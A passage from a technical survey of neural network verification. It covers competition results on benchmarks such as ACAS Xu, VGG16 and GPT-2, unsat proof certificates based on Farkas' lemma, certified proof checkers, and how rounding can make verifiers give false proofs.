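The ACAS Xu networks give the longest record of progress. In 2017, queries took between seconds and days, and five timed out. In 2026, the time limit was 116 seconds, and α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 queries, 139 of them unsat and 47 sat. PyRAT proved property 1, which accounted for four of the 2017 timeouts, in less than three seconds for each of the 45 networks.

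Faster hardware explains only part of this. The tool nnenum, which ran without a graphics processor, also proved all 139 unsat queries. Splitting is still necessary, since SuperSimple proved only 54 of them.

Queries that compare two runs are now practical for these networks too. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 "isomorphic" queries, 46 of them unsat, within time limits that averaged about 100 seconds. The 50 "monotonic" queries were all sat, and four tools found a violating pair of inputs for every one.

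Four tools also settled all 100 queries of the SAT ReLU benchmark, even though its networks resemble those in the NP-hardness proof.

### What makes a query hard

The number of parameters (weights and biases) says little about difficulty. In this table, "inputs" means the number of input values that vary:

| Benchmark | Parameters, largest network | Inputs | Queries | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Settled by PyRAT |
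|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU (drone control) | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| ViT (small transformers) | 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 70 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 119 |
| TLL (lattice networks) | 67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| cGAN (image generators) | 68 million | 5 | 21 | 20 | 19 |
| VGG16 (photographs) | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 15 |

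PyRAT proved 15 properties of VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, and none of the drone controller, which has 275. This is partly because the time limits averaged 20 minutes for VGG16 and less than half a minute for the controller. The domains also differ, since each controller query is about whether a simulated drone is stable throughout a region of positions and speeds, whereas each VGG16 query is about changes to a single photograph.

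The VGG16 queries range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 colour values in the photograph. Ladner and colleagues state how many values can change but not by how much, so readers cannot directly compare these results with those for a known ε.

The number of varying inputs affects how many ReLUs can switch between active and inactive. For example, a ReLU might add up 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and get a sum of 0.2 for the original image. If only one input can change by 0.05, the sum changes by at most 0.0005, and the ReLU stays active. If every input can change by that much, the sum can change by 5, and the ReLU may switch. When few inputs vary, most ReLUs in a large network can therefore stay fixed. The network is then nearly linear on the domain, and its millions of weights mainly make the matrix multiplications longer.

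A wider domain also lets more ReLUs switch. In the running example, the two sums at the input (0.6, 0.3) are x1 + x2 = 0.9 and x1 − x2 = 0.3. If each input moves by up to ε, each sum moves by up to 2ε. Neither ReLU can switch until ε reaches 0.15, and both can once ε passes 0.45.

The Relusplitter benchmark isolates the effect of these undecided ReLUs. Its authors, Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrite a network so that it computes the same function with more ReLUs that can switch. For example, if z always lies between 1 and 3, ReLU(z) is simply z, but it also equals:

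2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

Both new ReLUs in the rewritten network can switch between active and inactive within the domain, so the verifier has to handle two triangle relaxations instead of none. The domain, the requirement and the correct answer are unchanged. On 120 queries that mix original and rewritten networks, the top two tools settled all 120, PyRAT settled 94 and SuperSimple settled 52.

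### Memory

By 2021, according to Albarghouthi, relaxation-based methods had handled networks with up to a million neurons and more than thirty layers, mostly to prove robustness for images. Memory becomes a difficulty with large networks. CROWN's backward substitution has to store large matrices of coefficients as well as the network's weights, and standard software keeps all of them on one graphics processor.

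Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network with 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 ReLUs. It has just over a billion weights, which alone take about 4 GB. Calculating bounds for a batch of 2,048 inputs took 26.8 GB, more memory than the competition's graphics processors have. Dividing the matrices between two processors reduced this to 13.5 GB each, but their version of this method produced looser bounds for deeper networks.

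Their other method stores only the weights in pieces and reassembles each layer when the calculation reaches it. The bounds stay exactly the same, and peak memory falls by 34 to 39% on wide networks. They used it to complete an unsat proof for the larger of the two CIFAR-100 networks. Calculating bounds for a billion weights is therefore possible, but the bounds may be too loose to prove anything useful.

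### How training affects verification

Developers can also make a network easier to verify through certified training, in which the training objective includes bounds on the network's output over a box around each training image. Training then favours weights that keep these bounds tight.

Kaulen used this approach for six image classifiers, running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. "Wide" networks have more units per layer.

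| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

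Certified accuracy is 13 to 25 percentage points lower than standard accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. Training for a larger ε also lowers standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the normal network's standard accuracy is 84% when trained for 2/255 and 57% when trained for 8/255.

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out, so the table shows which network is easier to verify but not which is more robust. At ε = 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but if every timed-out image were robust, its figure would rise to 74.61%, against 72.62% for the normal one.

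Kaulen turned the harder cases into a competition benchmark. For each network, he chose two queries that had taken under 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100 seconds, three that had taken 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that had timed out. With an average of six minutes per query, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, Vibecheck 33 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple found 11 violating inputs, as many as the two leading tools, but did not prove any properties.

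### Binarised networks

No tool proved any property in the traffic-sign benchmark, which has three networks that classify German road signs. The networks are binarised, meaning that many of their internal values can only be −1 or 1. This reduces the memory and power they need, which makes them suitable for cars. The largest has 1.8 million parameters, far fewer than VGG16.

The difficulty comes from the sign function, which replaces ReLU and jumps from −1 to 1 when its input passes zero. If the input to a ReLU lies between −0.01 and 0.01, the triangle relaxation overstates the output by at most 0.005, and the error shrinks as the range narrows. For the sign function, even the tightest convex relaxation allows outputs close to 1 for inputs just below zero, where the true output is −1, so the maximum error stays close to 2 however narrow the range is.

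The benchmark tests three images per network, with changes of 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 brightness levels. α,β-CROWN also found inputs that violate 36 of the 45 properties, so at most nine could be true, and eight minutes per query weren't enough to prove any of those.

### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, are difficult to verify for a different reason. They process a sequence of items, such as pieces of text or patches of an image, and use a step called attention to set how much each item influences the others. Attention multiplies together values that each depend on the input, then applies the softmax function, which turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

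Interval arithmetic can bound products too loosely, as the two sums in the running example show. Each sum lies between −2 and 2, so interval arithmetic puts their product between −4 and 4. But (x1 + x2)·(x1 − x2) equals x1² − x2², which stays between −1 and 1 on the square. Huang, Wei and colleagues, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, propose adjustable linear bounds for such products, much as α-CROWN uses adjustable lines for ReLUs.

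The competition's ViT benchmark tests two image classifiers of this type. Its designers made them small enough to verify, with two or three layers and three attention heads (units that carry out attention in parallel). They also replaced the standard layer normalisation step with a simpler one. The classifiers classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. For ε = 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 123 of 200 queries and Vibecheck in 111. The tool ACT returned unsat for all 200, but the designers had removed most images with known violating inputs and warn that the benchmark may not expose false proofs.

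In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of even smaller transformers, trained to output the largest of K numbers. These bounds apply to accuracy over all possible inputs, not just those near one example. Running the network on every input would also give its accuracy, so they sought a shorter proof that uses knowledge of how the network works.

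"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tested 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the network, and more accurate explanations of how it worked gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle to larger models was structureless errors, which are small, patternless deviations from the explained algorithm that add up through the calculation.

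### Language models

Some verified properties of text-processing systems do not cover the language model. In SafeNLP, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 queries, but these concern only the classifier, with the language model's output taken as given.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the whole of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 small represents each token (a word or part of a word) as an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, and predicts the next token. They examined whether its prediction stays the same if every number in every embedding changes by up to 0.002. They reported that it does for 45 of 50 inputs when the prediction is compared with only the 20 most likely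 tokens, and for 20 of 50 when it is compared with the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

These results are weaker than an unsat answer because they depend on an error bound that hasn't been proven. The method approximates all the layers together by a linear function and adds an error term, which Zhang and colleagues estimated from samples and then doubled for safety. Attacks found no counterexample. The domain also contains no text except the original, because a change of 0.002 is, by their calibration, at most about 7% of the distance to the nearest other token.

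Verification time grows quickly with model size. For the second layer of GPT-2 small, checking which token an attention head attends to most took about 22 seconds per input. For the same layer of GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, it took about 45 minutes, even though the permitted change was half as large. The method certified 41% of those cases, while attacks failed to break 91%.

Researchers train simpler networks to imitate parts of a language model because the originals are hard to interpret. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bound how far an imitation can differ from the original within a set of internal values. They check one layer at a time because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They obtained bounds for GPT-2 and for individual layers of models with one to two billion parameters.

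These proofs for individual layers don't yet combine into a proof for the whole model. Ladner and Althoff built each layer's domain from the values that a sample of reworded sentences produced at that layer. A combined proof would have to show that every possible output of one layer falls inside the domain used for the next. In one GPT-2 layer, the domain was about five times too small to meet this condition.

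Deployed language models are much larger. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has a version with 405 billion parameters, more than 3,000 times as many as GPT-2 small. The requirements that matter for them are also different. A developer might want a guarantee that a model never explains how to make a weapon, whatever the prompt, but nobody knows how to write that requirement as a set of inequalities on the model's outputs. GPT-2's vocabulary already allows about 4 × 10^37 prompts of eight tokens, and real prompts can run to many thousands of tokens. The answer is also long, and the model produces it one token at a time, with each new token becoming part of the next input.

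## What does an unsat certificate contain, and how is it checked?

For each unsat answer counted in the previous section, the verifier printed "unsat" without showing why. An unsat certificate adds a proof that a proof checker can accept or reject, so the user has to trust only the checker, not the verifier.

In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added certificates to Marabou, a verifier based on the simplex method. They knew of no other neural network verifier that produced certificates, although solvers for purely logical formulas had done so for years.

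### Farkas' lemma

True inequalities stay true when we add them or multiply them by non-negative numbers. If combining a list of inequalities this way cancels all the variables and leaves a false statement, such as 2.5 ≤ 2, then no values of the variables can satisfy the whole list.

Farkas' lemma states that this always works for linear inequalities: a list of them has no solution exactly when some non-negative combination gives a contradiction. If we write the list as Ax ≤ b, with one inequality per row, the contradiction is a list of multipliers λ with these properties:

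λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0

The condition λᵀA = 0 makes the variables cancel, and λᵀb < 0 leaves the false statement that zero is at most a negative number. An equation counts as two inequalities, one in each direction, so its multiplier may be positive or negative.

A checker relies only on the easy half of Farkas' lemma, that a contradictory combination of the constraints rules out every solution. The harder half guarantees that multipliers giving such a combination exist whenever a linear program has no solution. The simplex method can produce these multipliers as it runs, so the verifier doesn't have to search for them afterwards.

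The lemma applies at the leaves of the branch-and-bound search tree, where the verifier has reached a contradiction from linear constraints alone. It doesn't apply directly to a query, because a ReLU isn't linear.

### The multipliers for the running example

For the requirement y < 2.5, the search tree of the running example had three leaves: the first ReLU inactive, the first active and the second inactive, and both active. As before, h1 and h2 are the outputs of the two ReLUs. Each leaf needs its own multipliers, and a dash marks an inequality that isn't available in that leaf:

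| Inequality | First inactive | First active, second inactive | Both active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 ≤ y (negated postcondition) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y ≤ h1 + h2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h1 ≤ 0 | 1 | – | – |
| h1 ≤ x1 + x2 | – | 1 | 1 |
| h2 ≤ 0 | – | 1 | – |
| h2 ≤ x1 − x2 | – | – | 1 |
| h2 ≤ 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 ≤ 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| x2 ≤ 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When both ReLUs are active, for example, the multipliers give:

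2.5 ≤ y ≤ h1 + h2 ≤ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1 ≤ 2

The other two columns also give 2.5 ≤ 2, so no leaf contains a violating input.

The inequality h2 ≤ 2 isn't part of the query, so it needs its own justification. First, adding x1 ≤ 1 and −x2 ≤ 1 shows that the second ReLU's input, x1 − x2, is at most 2. Then h2 ≤ 2 follows because a ReLU whose input is at most 2 can't output more than 2. This last step relies on the definition of the ReLU function, so no linear combination of inequalities can replace it. Certificates record this kind of deduction as a lemma, together with the multipliers for the linear part and the name of the rule for the ReLU part.

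### The proof tree

Marabou's certificates store the same information more compactly. Each variable has a lower and an upper limit, and everything else is an equation. For the running example, with z1 and z2 as the inputs of the two ReLUs, the equations are:

1. x1 + x2 − z1 = 0
2. x1 − x2 − z2 = 0
3. h1 + h2 − y = 0
4. h1 − z1 − a1 = 0
5. h2 − z2 − a2 = 0

The extra variables a1 and a2 measure how far each ReLU's output lies above its input. If a ReLU is active, its a is zero, and if it is inactive, its h is zero. A split therefore only changes some limits, and the five equations stay the same throughout the tree. The certificate needs multipliers only for the equations, because the checker can work out the rest from the limits. The whole certificate is:

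- Whole square, with the lemma h2 ≤ 2: multipliers (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the rule for upper limits of a ReLU
  - First ReLU inactive: multipliers (0, 0, 1, 0, 0)
  - First ReLU active
    - Second ReLU inactive: multipliers (1, 0, 1, −1, 0)
    - Second ReLU active: multipliers (1, 1, 1, −1, −1)

In the last leaf, the multipliers combine the five equations into one:

2·x1 + a1 + a2 − y = 0

In this leaf x1 is at most 1, a1 and a2 are zero, and y is at least 2.5. The left side is therefore at most 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so it can't equal zero.

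A real verifier tightens limits many thousands of times in one run, and storing a proof for each change would take too much memory. Isac and colleagues instead keep two lists of multipliers per variable, one for its current lower limit and one for its current upper limit. When a limit improves, Marabou replaces its list with one that derives the new limit directly from the query and the splits so far. The memory these lists need depends only on the numbers of variables and equations.

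Deductions from a ReLU still become separate lemmas. For example, a ReLU's output is never below its input, so if the output is at most 5, an earlier upper bound of 7 on the input can be lowered to 5.

### What the checker does

The checker goes through the tree from the root, keeping track of the limits that apply at each point. It accepts the certificate only if all of these conditions hold:

- The root matches the query's equations, limits and ReLUs.
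- Each split covers every case. If the split is on a ReLU, that ReLU must appear in the query, and the two branches must make it active and inactive.
- Each lemma follows from limits already established, by a rule on a list agreed in advance.
- At each leaf, the combined equation contradicts the limits.

If a bug had made the verifier skip the case where both ReLUs are active, the remaining leaves would still contain valid contradictions, but the checker would reject the certificate because a branch is missing. For the false requirement y < 1.5, the tree could be complete, but the last leaf would fail. The left side of its combined equation could be as high as 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and no other multipliers could give a contradiction, because that leaf contains inputs that violate the requirement.

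*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time to check one list of multipliers grows only in proportion to the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the numbers. The checker doesn't need to search, solve linear programs, choose splits or even divide.

Checking the certificate requires exact arithmetic. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.1 comes out as about −3 × 10^−17 instead of zero, and a checker that accepts any negative total would treat this as a contradiction. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) therefore uses fractions of whole numbers, which a computer can add and multiply without rounding.

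The multipliers themselves can be slightly wrong. Suppose rounding changes the first multiplier in the last leaf from 1 to 0.999. The terms no longer cancel perfectly, and the combined equation becomes:

1.999·x1 − 0.001·x2 + 0.001·z1 + a1 + a2 − y = 0

With x2 at least −1 and z1 at most 2, the left side is still at most −0.498, so the contradiction is valid even though the multiplier is not the intended one. A verifier can therefore search with fast, rounded arithmetic and leave the exact calculation to the checker. Rounding is a problem only if the errors exceed the margin, and the checker then rejects the leaf.

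### The first experiment

Isac and colleagues tested their certificates on four properties of each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, a total of 180 queries. Marabou returned unsat for 113 of them. The certificates had over 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 each.

The checker rejected 77 leaves, about 0.005% of the total. A certificate proves the whole query unsat only if every leaf passes, and 16 of the 113 certificates (14%) had at least one rejected leaf. The researchers passed the 77 leaves to cvc5, a slower solver that uses sound arithmetic, and it showed that each was unsat in under 20 seconds. Marabou's answers on those leaves were therefore right, and only its multipliers were wrong, probably because of rounding.

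This suggests that a fast verifier could do most of the search and an exact solver could repair the few leaves that fail. Solvers like cvc5 perform badly on whole networks, but the splits had already made these leaves much simpler than the original queries. If the exact solver also produces proofs, those proofs can replace the faulty parts of the certificate.

Producing certificates increased Marabou's running time by 5.7% on average, and checking them took 66.5% less time on average than solving the queries. The 5.7% probably understates how much switching to certificates slows Marabou down, because the researchers turned off several parts of it that couldn't yet produce proofs. They left on a preprocessing step that simplifies the query before the proof begins, and the certificates don't cover that step.

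### A checker with its own correctness proof

Marabou's checker is a C++ program that uses rounded arithmetic, so it may have bugs too. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) presents a replacement, along with a proof that it is correct. The new checker uses exact arithmetic. It is written in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant (a program that checks mathematical proofs), so the researchers could run the checker and prove theorems about the same code.

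Their main theorem is that if the checker accepts a certificate, the query has no solution. The proof works from the leaves up to the root. At a leaf, the easy half of Farkas' lemma shows that there is no solution, and its formal proof takes nearly 200 lines. At a split, the researchers proved that any solution of the query also solves at least one of the two branches, so if neither branch has a solution, the query above the split has none either.

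They tested the checker on a network that predicts vehicle collisions and on robot controllers, using certificates smaller than 5 MB. The times are averages per query:

| Benchmark | ReLUs | Certificates | Solving | Marabou's checker | Proved checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collisions | 137 | 276 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 180 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

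Both checkers accepted all 456 certificates. The proved checker took more than four times as long as Marabou took to find the answers, and hundreds to thousands of times as long as Marabou's own checker. Desmartin and colleagues attribute this partly to exact arithmetic and partly to storing data in lists, which are convenient for proofs but slow to search.

The absence of failures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the size limit excluded another 50 certificates and the networks are much smaller than those of ACAS Xu. The researchers also switched off Marabou's lemmas about ReLUs, so the checker only had to handle splits and linear combinations. A certificate for the running example could avoid its lemma by splitting on the second ReLU in the first leaf too, but on a larger network these extra splits can multiply quickly.

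### Certificates from faster verifiers

Marabou is far from the fastest verifier, and the fast ones rely on bound propagation, which its certificates don't support. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025), avoided this problem by leaving out the multipliers. Their certificate lists only the splits that lead to each leaf. For the running example, the main part would be:

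```
(assert (or
  (and (< N_1 0))
  (and (>= N_1 0) (< N_2 0))
  (and (>= N_1 0) (>= N_2 0))))
```

N_1 and N_2 stand for the two ReLUs, and each line starting with "and" describes a leaf. The format, called APTP (activation pattern tree proof), resembles VNN-LIB. Almost any verifier that splits on ReLUs can write it, because it only has to record its splits. Duong and colleagues added it to α,β-CROWN and to NeuralSAT, another verifier that uses a graphics processor.

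The program APTPchecker confirms that the leaves cover all cases and then solves each leaf again. It gives the leaf's constraints to Gurobi, a commercial solver, as a mixed-integer program in which the undecided ReLUs can still be active or inactive. If Gurobi finds a solution in any leaf, APTPchecker does not certify the answer. The checker also tries to save work by testing the case above a leaf. If that case is impossible, it can skip the leaf's sibling.

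The main experiment used 16 image classifiers, with 64 to 3,920 ReLUs and up to 1.7 million parameters, and tested 25 true robustness properties on each. A query counted as solved if verification, certificate production and checking all finished within 1,000 seconds.

| Network type | Queries | NeuralSAT with APTPchecker | Marabou with its checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 200 | 186 | 69 |
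| Convolutional | 200 | 177 | 1 |

The difference is partly due to the verifiers, since the time limit includes their search. To compare the checkers alone, Duong and colleagues extracted APTP certificates for 54 queries that Marabou had solved. The slowest check took 785 seconds with Marabou's checker and 38 seconds with APTPchecker.

APTPchecker certified between 93.7% and 99.4% of the answers that came with a certificate, across two configurations each of NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN. Duong and colleagues attribute the remaining cases to leaves that were too hard to solve again, unlike the failures caused by wrong multipliers in Marabou's certificates. With the best configuration of each verifier, certificates had an average of 230 leaves for α,β-CROWN and 95 for NeuralSAT. NeuralSAT's leaves were harder, with an average of 601 undecided ReLUs compared with 414 for α,β-CROWN.

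These certificates are small because the checker does much of the work. A certificate with no splits, the extreme case, would leave the entire query to Gurobi. The user has to trust Gurobi, a large program that calculates with rounded numbers. APTPchecker has only about 800 lines of code, and Duong and colleagues give a mathematical argument that its method is correct if the solver is. They suggest using several solvers to guard against errors in any one. They also used an automated tool to test a simplified version of the code, but the test assumed that Gurobi's answers were correct and covered only some of the program's possible runs.

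A certificate for bound propagation could also contain multipliers. In the running example, the triangle relaxation's upper limit of 3 proves y < 3.5 without a split. The only new item in the certificate would be the inequality h ≤ z/2 + 1, which holds for z between −2 and 2. A checker can confirm it by comparing the line with the ReLU at those two end points, because a line that is at or above the ReLU at both is also at or above it in between. In a deep network, however, the input limits that define each triangle also need proofs, which use the triangles of earlier layers. A complete certificate would have to record every limit the proof uses, for every case in the search.

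*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* describes exact checks for propagated bounds and for cuts, with worked examples. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* also combines propagation with certificates, but makes no claims about speed. It is therefore unclear how large such certificates would be for α,β-CROWN's hardest proofs.

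The organisers of VNN-COMP list requiring proofs for unsat answers as a longer-term goal. The existing formats would first have to cover more methods. APTP, for example, describes splits on ReLUs. Duong and colleagues left ACAS Xu out of their tests because verifiers can solve those queries without splitting on any ReLUs. Marabou's format allows splits on an input range, but the leading tools don't produce the multipliers it requires.

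### Making certificates smaller

If NP and coNP differ, no format can keep certificates short for every query, but many certificates are longer than necessary. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) found that the final proof does not use most of the lemmas Marabou stores.

The method starts at a leaf and checks which limits the leaf's combined equation uses. If a lemma established one of those limits, the method keeps the lemma and checks its multipliers in the same way. It deletes anything it doesn't reach. In the running example, the leaf where the first ReLU is inactive uses h2 ≤ 2, so that lemma stays. A lemma that h1 ≤ 2 would be true but unnecessary.

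The method can delete some lemmas even though the proof uses them, because the contradiction still holds without them. Suppose the query had already provided the looser limit h2 ≤ 2.3. Without the lemma, the left side of the leaf's equation would be at most 2.3 − 2.5 = −0.2 instead of −0.5. This is still negative, so the method can delete the lemma. When it can delete some of these lemmas but not all of them together, one version of the method starts with those that contribute least. Another starts with those that depend on the most other lemmas, since deleting them may make the others unnecessary too.

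The following averages are for this last version. Certificate size is the number of lists of multipliers, one for each leaf or lemma.

| Benchmark | Size before | Size after | Checking before | Checking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66.4 s | 8.2 s |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 163,592 | 51,493 | 13.8 s | 2.8 s |
| CORA (digit classifier) | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633 s | 365 s |
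| MaxLeaky (wine classifier) | 55,343 | 34,847 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,027 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s |
| SafeNLP | 55,067 | 10,063 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |

Minimisation made verification up to 20% slower, but the added time was usually less than the time saved in checking. In the CORA results, checking the unminimised proofs took an average of 1,633 seconds, longer than the 1,278 seconds it took to find them.

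Memory was often a bigger problem than time. An ACAS Xu network in Marabou's encoding has roughly 600 equations, so 302,021 lists with one 64-bit number per equation would take about 1.5 GB. Some certificates are much larger than average. With 16 GB of memory, Marabou ran out on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries. When it deleted unused lemmas during the search, it never ran out, and the number of unsat answers rose from 82 to 107, but 29 queries then reached the five-hour time limit.

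Deleting lemmas helped less on SafeNLP, where the memory limit was 2 GB. Marabou originally ran out of memory on 272 of the 1,080 queries, and the best version of the method reduced this to 208. Failed proofs were rare by comparison. Isac and colleagues report one ACAS Xu query on which the checker rejected the certificate in some runs and Marabou ran out of memory in others.

Producing certificates therefore still makes verifiers much less capable. Even with minimisation, Marabou solved at most 151 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries within five hours each, counting both sat and unsat answers. In the 2026 competition, which didn't require certificates, α,β-CROWN solved all 186 queries within 116 seconds each. The machines were different, but the gap is too large to be due to hardware alone.

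Another way to shrink a certificate is to prove the requirement for a simpler network, called an abstract network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes certificates that combine a proof that the abstract network never violates the requirement with a proof that its possible outputs include every output of the original.

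In the running example, we could replace the second ReLU with its range, from 0 to 2. The abstract network then has one ReLU and gives a range of outputs for each input:

ReLU(x1 + x2) + [0, 2]

The abstract network's output never exceeds 4, which proves y < 4.5. The second part of the certificate would prove that h2 always lies between 0 and 2. The abstract network is too coarse to prove y < 2.5, so the verifier would have to restore the second ReLU. In larger networks, the method merges groups of ReLUs with similar ranges. Elboher and colleagues published the method before implementing it, so they have no results on certificate size, checking time or failed proofs.

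### Proving the verifier correct instead

A one-time proof that the verifier never returns a false unsat would remove the need for a certificate for each query. Desmartin and colleagues judge such a proof "close to infeasible" for a mature verifier such as Marabou, because Marabou is a complex library that runs on several platforms. According to Duong and colleagues, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each have about 20,000 lines of code.

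A less ambitious option is to prove only the mathematics behind a verifier. Elboher and colleagues mention a programming language for this purpose. Developers use it to describe how their verifier bounds each operation, and a tool checks that the bounds are sound. This can expose a wrong formula for a relaxation, but the verifier's code may still implement a correct formula incorrectly.

Anthropic reported AI-written software proofs in October 2026, which weakens the case against proving the verifier itself correct. Much of the difficulty was the amount of skilled human work, and a proof assistant can check a proof regardless of who or what wrote it. The theorem is also fairly short, since it only has to state that if the verifier returns unsat, no input violates the property.

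Other difficulties remain even if the proofs become easy to write. A proof about α,β-CROWN's code would need exact descriptions of the arithmetic on the graphics processor and of every library and outside solver the code uses. If the verifier ignores rounding errors, the theorem may be false, and developers would have to change the verifier before they could prove the theorem. They would also have to update the proof whenever they changed the code, and verifiers change quickly. Vibecheck, for example, took two months to build.

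A proof checker is easier to prove correct with the same AI tools because it is small and changes rarely, and one checker can serve many versions of a verifier. Desmartin and colleagues have already proved the basic version correct. The missing parts are well defined: rules for ReLU lemmas, support for relaxations, and faster ways of storing the data.

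## When can an unsat answer be wrong for the network that runs?

An unsat answer can be wrong for the network that runs for two reasons. The verifier may be wrong about the mathematical network, because its code has a bug or because rounding errors affect its result. Even if the verifier is right, the computer that runs the network may compute a slightly different function from the one verified.

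Rounding inside the verifier can cause a false unsat. Suppose a network's last step adds ten values, each at most 0.1, and the requirement is that the sum stays below 1. Standard 64-bit floating-point numbers can't represent 0.1 exactly, and the nearest one is larger by about 6 × 10^−18. The exact sum of ten of these stored numbers is slightly more than 1, so the requirement fails. But a program that adds them one at a time, rounding after each addition, gets 0.9999999999999999. A verifier that calculates its upper bound this way wrongly concludes that the sum stays below 1 and returns unsat.

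If the computer running the network adds the values in the same order, the largest output is also 0.9999999999999999 and no violation occurs. If it adds the values in pairs and then adds up the pairs, the output is exactly 1, which violates the requirement. The query doesn't specify the order of the additions, so its result can't be used to tell which case applies.

A verifier can guard against its own rounding by always rounding upper limits up and lower limits down. In the example, the upper limit is then above 1 and the verifier can't return unsat. In the report by Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT's developers say their tool stays sound despite rounding, but they claim this only for ordinary processors. In the 2026 competition, PyRAT ran on a machine with a graphics processor.

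### Tests with known answers

Two benchmarks in the 2026 competition test whether verifiers give false proofs. SAT ReLU has 50 sat and 50 unsat queries. SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, has 60 queries about two networks. Its designers hid violating inputs in some of the queries, where ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them. A verifier with faulty bounds may return unsat on these queries even though the designers know of a violation.

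These are the results for the six highest-scoring tools and for the baseline tool, SuperSimple:

| Tool | SAT ReLU: unsat / sat | SAT ReLU: penalties | SoundnessBench: unsat / sat | SoundnessBench: penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 / 50 | 0 | 14 / 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 50 / 50 | 0 | 14 / 39 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 39 / 50 | 0 | 14 / 7 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 50 / 50 | 0 | 14 / 13 | 8 |
| NNV | 0 / 50 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
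| CORA | 50 / 49 | 1 | 14 / 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 31 / 34 | 14 | 11 / 0 | 0 |

SoundnessBench's violating inputs were hidden well enough that SuperSimple's attack found none of them. α,β-CROWN found the most, but it lost first place on its own team's benchmark because of a single penalty. Its 59 correct answers earned 590 points, and the 150-point penalty reduced that to 440, below Vibecheck's 530.

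All the penalties on SAT ReLU were for satisfiable queries. The tools may have given false proofs, or they may have returned invalid counterexamples. In the 3-SAT encoding described earlier, a violating input must have every coordinate at exactly 0 or 1, and it meets the output conditions with no margin. If an attack stops at 0.999 instead of 1, the second output is 0.001 instead of 0, and the counterexample is invalid. Ladner and colleagues don't report which mistake each tool made.

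### What the competition's penalties count

The same uncertainty affects the penalty totals for the whole main track. The organisers list them under "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample, so the totals include penalties both for false unsat answers and for sat answers with a missing or invalid counterexample.

| Tool | Penalties | Where most of them occurred |
|---|---|---|
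| Agate | 955 | SafeNLP (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | SafeNLP (86) |
| nnenum | 58 | SafeNLP (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU (14) |
| ACT | 10 | Distribution shift (7) |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN (2) |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench (1) |

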